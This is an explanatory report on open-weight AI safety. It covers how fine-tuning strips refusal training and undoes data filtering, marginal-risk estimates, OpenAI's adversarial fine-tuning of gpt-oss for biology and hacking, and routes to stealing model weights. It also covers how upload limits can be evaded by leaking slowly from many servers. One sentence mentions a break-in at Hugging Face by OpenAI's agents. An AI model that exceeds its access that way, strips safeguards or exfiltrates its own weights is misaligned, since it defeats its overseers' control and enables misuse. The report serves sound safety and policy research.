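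Other researchers soon tested the method more widely. O'Brien and colleagues report that studies by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that the best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. A defence trained against a few kinds of attack can fail against another kind, or against the same kind with different settings. Its inventors have to guess which attacks to test, and an attacker with the weights needs to find only one that works.

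Some defences also fail without any fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that designers of recent defences assume attackers must teach the model something new, although pretrained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge. Across three sets of harmful requests, simple, well-known attacks raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

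Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing copies after release, and several of them involve better testing. Researchers have no standard set of attacks, and they measure durability in different ways (training steps, tokens, computing and effort), so their claims are hard to compare. Most have tested safeguards only against fine-tuning, although other changes to a model's weights can also weaken them.

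### Keeping the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that a model's ignorance can last. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in how much text related to biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

The strongest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. This two-step process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

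To see what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

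They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after the same amount of training on Wikipedia text. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind can weaken a safeguard by accident, and it quickly undid circuit breaking.

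The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were modest. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, and did not try to match the performance of other models of the same size. Filtering out one document in twelve might cause losses that show up only in a stronger model or on tests they didn't run.

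Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still reason about a text on a subject they knew little about. Circuit breaking helped because it impaired the model's use of such text. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

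This weakness is serious in a private copy, because the owner can connect the model to a search engine or a folder of papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model's help may be limited. That argument is convincing when the answer is in one passage, but less so when someone has to find twenty papers, decide which to trust and fit them together. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

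### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, because a long article may contain only a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. In the most effective version, a classifier picked out medical tokens and the researchers replaced them with a blank marker.

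The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they did about as well as unfiltered models in subjects outside biology and medicine.

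The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining. Undoing the filter takes much less fine-tuning than one might expect from that factor. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning after token filtering as after RMU, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training.

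Rathi and Radford's experiments also suggest that a model can learn to decline a subject it knows little about, at least when its training data is filtered by token rather than by document. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago had raised a related concern, telling the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material might fail to detect malicious uses. After some refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

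In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The settings differ slightly between the two model sizes.

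| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Token filtering | 160,000 tokens | 230,000 tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

Every method failed within the attack budget. Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by three in the small model and by twenty in the large one, which is encouraging if the trend continues. But the absolute amounts of data are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and two million is 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data.

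*Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models withstood training on 305 million tokens, used a different measure, which may be why these numbers seem to contradict it. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed before it could predict medical articles, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can learn quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, which a model has to learn from the attacker's text or work out before it can answer. The second measure is closer to what matters for misuse, though a multiple-choice test is still very different from laboratory work.

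None of these experiments used a model close to the size of a frontier model. The 2026 studies used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, and even the models in that study were far smaller than Kimi K3. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in very large models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues cite only one result from a large release, a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's filtering of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell whether this was because of the model's scale or the particular filter.

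### What an attacker would have to spend

The computing for an attack costs very little. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour for the slightly older H100, the same number of chip-hours would cost about $70. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands.

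O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the harder part. Their attacks used a ready-made collection of documents, and its creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that gathering good data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless proxy, and an attacker with enough expertise to collect it would also need the model less. This argument depends on how good the data would have to be, which nobody knows.

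Once one person has restored a model's missing knowledge, they can publish the result, as people already do with stripped models, and everyone else can download it. Filtering therefore protects well against a lone novice as long as no skilled group has restored the knowledge and shared it. It offers much less protection against a well-funded group with its own biologists.

### Could filtering work for hacking?

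All the filtering experiments described above concern biology or medicine, and there are reasons to expect worse results for cyber. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on specialist facts. The details of how a particular virus changes are precise, rare knowledge of the kind they describe, but the ability to attack software mostly isn't. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and write and debug programs. A model learns these skills from the same ordinary code that makes it useful to programmers.

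A developer could still remove specialist material, such as malware and accounts of past attacks, from the training data. That might make a model slower or less reliable at exploiting common weaknesses. But in cyber work, a model can often get the missing information during the task. ExploitBench supplies both the flawed program and the patch, and an attacker's model can read a target's documentation and error messages. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering had little effect once the relevant text was in the prompt.

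Casper and colleagues treat the question as open because offensive hacking and defensive security are closely intertwined. They read the evidence as showing that filters last when they remove a whole field of science or engineering and fail when they target a niche topic. For hacking, that field would be something like programming, which few developers would give up. Rathi and Radford favour filtering but also say it is hard to get right for dual-use information.

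A filter strong enough to prevent exploit development would also hurt defenders. It would probably have made open-weight models less useful to Hugging Face when the company investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. GLM-5.2's performance on ExploitBench suggests that refusal training has the same problem. For now, developers have no durable way to limit the cyber risk of an open release while keeping the model good at code, so their options are to release a weaker model or wait.

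### Will developers filter?

Filtering looks more promising for biology, but the developer decides whether to do it. It takes little compute, but the developer must decide before pretraining and may discover that a filter has failed only after a long and expensive run. Filtering also makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering noticeably worsened performance on biology questions and barely affected performance on general ones. A company that hopes to sell to drug developers has a reason to avoid that loss.

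Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of closed models could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to customers they trust. The choice is harder for the developer of an open-weight model, who has to settle on one version for everyone.

Some developers filter their training data anyway. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of two specialised biology models did so. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Among general models, O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but none that explained precisely what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. Filtering does not always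 target weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

Few developers publish tests that would show whether a safeguard lasts. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to fine-tune the model for harm before releasing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed. A developer that skips such tests can advertise a high refusal rate without knowing how long it would last.

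Developers face little outside pressure to do more. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open-source ones. China regulates its developers, but Graham Webster of Stanford notes that its rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Only a few companies release the strongest open-weight models, and if one of them declines to filter, attackers can choose its model, which could undo much of the benefit of the others' filtering.

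A legal duty to filter would also create a risk of censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model. Users would find it hard to restore this information because it would be missing from the weights, just as attackers would find it hard to restore knowledge of weapons. It therefore matters more who chooses the subjects as filtering becomes more durable.

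## How is the added risk of a release measured?

Before it publishes a model's weights, a developer needs some idea of how much more harm will follow than if it kept them private. The model's abilities alone don't settle this, because would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks and other models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed estimating the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. They adapted a six-step procedure from computer security:

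1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

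Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their main criticism was that most of the studies did not clearly compare the model with what people already had. One study showed that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The same information is on the internet, so the finding does not show that the models made an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues considered the studies insufficient as evidence of added risk, but did not call them wrong.

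They also tried the procedure on two threats themselves. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk low. Attackers had long had other tools for this, no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but a fine-tuned image model lets someone with no skill make them of a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

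The low rating for cyber dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it needs checking again as models improve. The procedure also has no step for weighing the risk against the benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of.

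### A formula with invented numbers

For a single threat, such as a deliberate release of a pathogen, a rough formula combines the main quantities:

added deaths ≈ attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success × years until an equally capable model would have been freely available anyway

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year, the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, each success kills 10,000 people, and another developer would have published an equally capable model half a year later. The release then adds 20 × 0.002 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 200 expected deaths.

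That figure is an average over very different outcomes. Ten attempts are made in half a year. If the release raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 3%. Most likely nobody dies, with or without the release, but the release adds a small chance of 10,000 deaths.

The added risk also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. In the table, the chance of success with the new model is always 0.3%, and only the baseline changes. These numbers are invented too.

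| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success without the new model | Rise (percentage points) | Expected added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.10% | 0.20 | 200 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 0.16% | 0.14 | 140 |
| Existing open-weight models | 0.28% | 0.02 | 20 |

Web search is a common baseline. A study of terrorist misuse in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, defines uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. The developers of Apertus, a medium-sized open-weight model, made a similar comparison. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that they removed the model's refusals and asked it for help making chemical, explosive and similar weapons at home. They concluded that none of the recipes they examined was sufficient by itself or added anything to what is on the web. They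 left out biological weapons because making them requires specialised equipment.

Both comparisons concern information, whereas the formula needs the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone with better instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

When the baseline is a closed model, the measured added risk depends on how well that model's safeguards work. If attackers can easily jailbreak it, they gain little from the release of similar weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe.

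The right baseline for a decision about one release is the most useful thing attackers already have, which in the table is an existing open-weight model. The figure of 200 includes harm that earlier models had already made possible, so it is a better guide to how dangerous open-weight models have become as a group.

The last term can matter as much as the baseline. If an equally capable model would have come out after two months, the 200 deaths fall to about 67, and if it would have taken two years, they rise to 800. Half a year is plausible for a developer that releases a model as capable as the best closed ones, since open-weight models have recently taken about four to six months to catch up in general capability. A developer that only matches what its open-weight rivals are about to publish could argue that the wait would have been a few weeks. But a release can also help rivals build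 their next models, so it may bring forward a more dangerous one.

The formula leaves out several other effects. A capable model might tempt more people to try an attack, or make a successful one deadlier, which would raise the total. Defenders' use of the same model would lower it. The number of attempts also depends on who can run the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, that the largest models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and expertise. That is less reassuring now that anyone can rent a suitable server for under $100 an hour, though the expertise is still a barrier.

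### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Nobody has good figures for most of these inputs. Measuring the rise in the chance of success would take trials in which people attempt the work with and without the model, so developers usually rely on test scores. These scores can mislead if the developer tests only the version it releases. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe requests. Mistral's 96.6% for Large 4 is a figure of this kind. An attacker can remove the refusals, so the team removed them from gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025.

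The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build one from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

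The biology version learned to search the web while it worked. Its training material included public biology question sets, data made with specialists, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for the biology version to find. The researchers added the protocols because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at this kind of troubleshooting. They compared the trained model with human experts on four internal tests.

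| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above experts |
| Tacit Knowledge | Obscure practical knowledge, in multiple-choice form | 80% | below experts |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used | 36.4% | below experts |

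The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, which hid its ability to outscore the experts. On the other three tests, a lack of knowledge or skill limited its score.

The closed model in the comparison was a version of o3 without refusals. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point on Tacit Knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but its lead was clear only on TroubleshootingBench. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, and all four were within the margin of error of one another on the Gryphon questions. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

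For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. They tested it on a separate set of professional-level challenges and on five cyber ranges, and compared it only with o3. Training raised the professional-level score by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the ranges unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on someone else's live network.

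OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The researchers judged that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and that judgment contributed to the decision to release it.

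The timing of the comparison affected that judgement. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the evaluation, and after adding them OpenAI found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. The added risk had shrunk within weeks because other developers had published stronger models.

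The study's weaknesses bias its results in different directions. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. Using o3 without refusals as the closed baseline has the opposite effect, because the public could only use o3 with its safeguards on. The researchers meant this baseline as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. They also acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, and that a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

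The study also helps explain why OpenAI's data filtering seemed to have so little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by only about half, a much milder treatment than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The fine-tuned model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This result is weak evidence about whether stricter filtering would work in a large model.

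### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training on protocol errors, replaced a flawed version of ProtocolQA and reported more clearly how much refusals affected the scores.

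METR (2025) contributed 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than experts on certain tests, but they can't see what results would have led OpenAI to classify it as High.

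OpenAI also limited what METR could examine. METR's recommendations had to be achievable within 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It reports making one material edit at OpenAI's request, which did not change its conclusions.

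### How small steps add up

Developers who compare each new model with existing ones can approve every release in a series that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose five developers release models in turn, each raising an attacker's chance of success by another 0.04 percentage points. With the other invented inputs unchanged, each developer can report that its release adds 40 expected deaths. After the fifth release, the chance has risen by the full 0.2 points, adding 400 expected deaths a year. The five estimates total only 200 because each developer counted half a year of harm and assumed that somebody else would have caused the rest.

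*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* argues that the choice of baseline can hide growing risk. With a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, shows the total increase. The paper found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make an unacceptable increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps.

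A common argument is that one developer's restraint achieves little if attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic argued in its framework at the time that if a competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, relaxing its own would add only a small risk. OpenAI made a similar argument but promised to stay more protective than the competitor. A commenter on LessWrong illustrated the point with an example of three developers, each likely to build a catastrophically dangerous AI, in which removing one developer lowered the chance of disaster only from 89% to 86%.

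This reply is correct about a single developer if the models really are equivalent. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards. Published weights make this easier, but a fair comparison would also require fine-tuning the competitor's model, which OpenAI did not do. Williams and colleagues also note that two models with different strengths can be more harmful together than either is alone.

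However, this reply doesn't address the total risk. In the example with five developers, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would prevent few deaths, even though stopping together would prevent all 400 a year. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, in case a series of open-weight releases reaches a dangerous level without any obvious jump. Developers would then need to report results against both a fixed baseline and the latest models, and agree in advance on the level of risk at which to stop.

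A developer that adopts a fixed limit on its own may fall behind its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises this concern about fixed baselines but acknowledges that moving baselines may allow "risk creep". A fixed limit would therefore work best if the leading open-weight developers shared it. Tse and colleagues propose "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They argue that because open-weight developers cannot add controls after release, they should set their warning levels lower than closed developers do.

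### Who tests the other models?

Few developers have done studies like OpenAI's. DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. The Apertus developers tested a version of their model without refusals, but the model was less capable and the tests covered a narrower set of threats. Z.ai, which reportedly had no safety framework for GLM-5.2, has now helped to write one, but this does not itself provide test results.

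Governments have done some of the testing instead. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release, but behind the leading American models. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered safeguards, though without modifying the weights. Comparisons like these help show how far a model trails the frontier. To estimate how much risk its release adds, evaluators would also have to fine-tune it for harm and compare it with the best open-weight models already available, fine-tuned in the same way.

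Outside evaluators can sometimes start testing a model before its weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come, so the two institutes appear to have finished it within those eleven days. OpenAI allowed 14 working days for its reviewers' recommendations, and that was only for changes to a study already under way. Eleven days is enough for a quick check of capability, but probably not for a full attempt to find out what an attacker could do with the model.

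## Could a frontier model be stolen, and what would the thief gain?

A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and then decide to keep the weights private, but theft removes that choice. A thief may also get a version that the developer never meant to release, such as one without refusal training, and may get it months before any open-weight model is as capable.

The most detailed public study of how a frontier model could be stolen is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They reviewed past cyberattacks and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Their scale of five security levels has become a common way to discuss how well a company protects its weights.

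### Attackers and security levels

RAND divides attackers into five classes according to their money, skill, staff and existing access. Each class has a matching security level, which is the protection a company needs to stop most attacks by that class. Each level includes the protections of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
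| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, reasonably up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of security |
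| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at top priority. A laboratory at SL4 might fend off a state's routine attempts for years, then lose its weights once the state's leaders made stealing a particular model a top priority.

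In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that no company could yet reach SL5 and that one would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. They also thought standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a problem for companies that sell access to their models over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for running models at SL5, using links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Its drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change.

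The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### The ways in

RAND lists 38 methods that could help an attacker get a model's weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups, with 15 methods in total, cover ordinary computer intrusion:

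- running unauthorised code on the company's machines;
- using employees' passwords and other login details;
- breaking the system that decides who has access;
- avoiding that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights.

Another five methods are specific to AI, including distillation, even though it doesn't take the weights themselves. Three involve eavesdropping or reaching computers that are cut off from the internet. Seven require physical access and range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and the last five rely on people, through bribery, extortion or getting an accomplice hired.

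RAND used the experts' opinions to score each attacker class's chance of succeeding with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

Strong protection against one group of attack methods does little against another. RAND gives the example of a breach at LastPass, a password-manager company, that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Similarly, a laboratory could encrypt its main copy of the weights and still have a forgotten copy stolen.

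The experts generally agreed that employees and other insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to a few tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's partial solution is to let researchers work with the model through tightly restricted software, so that fewer people need direct access to the weights.

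RAND's 2024 scores may now be too low for the weaker attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. A criminal group with a similar model could try methods that once required the staff of an intelligence agency. Laboratories can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more.

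### What the laboratories report

Anthropic introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Anthropic aimed these measures at non-state attackers and expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

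The ASL-3 standard covered states' broad, untargeted hacking, but Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, the people who would probably be best placed to steal a frontier model's weights. On paper, the range of attackers it covered was close to the range that RAND's SL3 should stop.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum that Anthropic will "maintain or improve".

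SL4 appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly that level of security for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, or one that could automate AI research. It does not promise to reach SL4 by itself because, it argues, if careful developers paused to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It does promise to fund and complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

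Even SL4 might not be enough to meet Anthropic's recommendation for models that automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that the theft of such a model would not make even users backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. By RAND's definitions, stopping a top-priority operation by such a state requires SL5.

OpenAI strengthened its protections when Astra's hacking ability became clear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced better protection and encryption for weights, tighter limits on network access, and more monitoring. The company also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during and after training,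 and restricts access to them.

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder on that computer could try to copy them then. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it an important next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

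These accounts come from the companies themselves, which name kinds of protection but don't give enough detail for an outsider to judge how well they work, partly because that detail would also help attackers. Anthropic intends to have independent experts review its risk reports, but such a review wouldn't test whether someone could break in. When OpenAI announced its August measures, it promised outside testing only of Astra's capabilities.

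In a 2026 follow-up about protecting research secrets, RAND wrote only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in its lower levels. The leading laboratories are probably well protected against opportunistic thieves and somewhat protected against organised criminals. None of these documents shows that a laboratory could stop a state that made stealing the laboratory's weights a priority.

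### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, and their size makes them easier to protect than most secrets. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* contrasts them in this respect with the emails or source code that hackers usually steal. A model's replies are mostly text and take up very little space, so a company can limit how much data leaves its servers and still answer its customers. According to Roy Rinberg, who co-wrote a paper on the technique, Anthropic has adopted such limits.

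A thief could copy 1.4 terabytes of model weights, roughly the size of Kimi K3, in about four hours at 100 megabytes a second, which is fast enough to finish overnight. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take about 16 days, giving the security team much longer to notice.

The limit could be far lower for a single server. If a server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, at about four bytes of text per token, it needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying out the weights would take more than a year.

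A large service has many servers, however. An intruder who controlled a thousand of them could copy a different part of the file from each and finish in about ten hours. That would use the service's entire allowance and leave no room for customers' replies, so someone would surely notice. Using only 1% of the allowance would take about 40 days and be much harder to detect. The limit therefore works best with monitoring that can find a small, steady leak within weeks.

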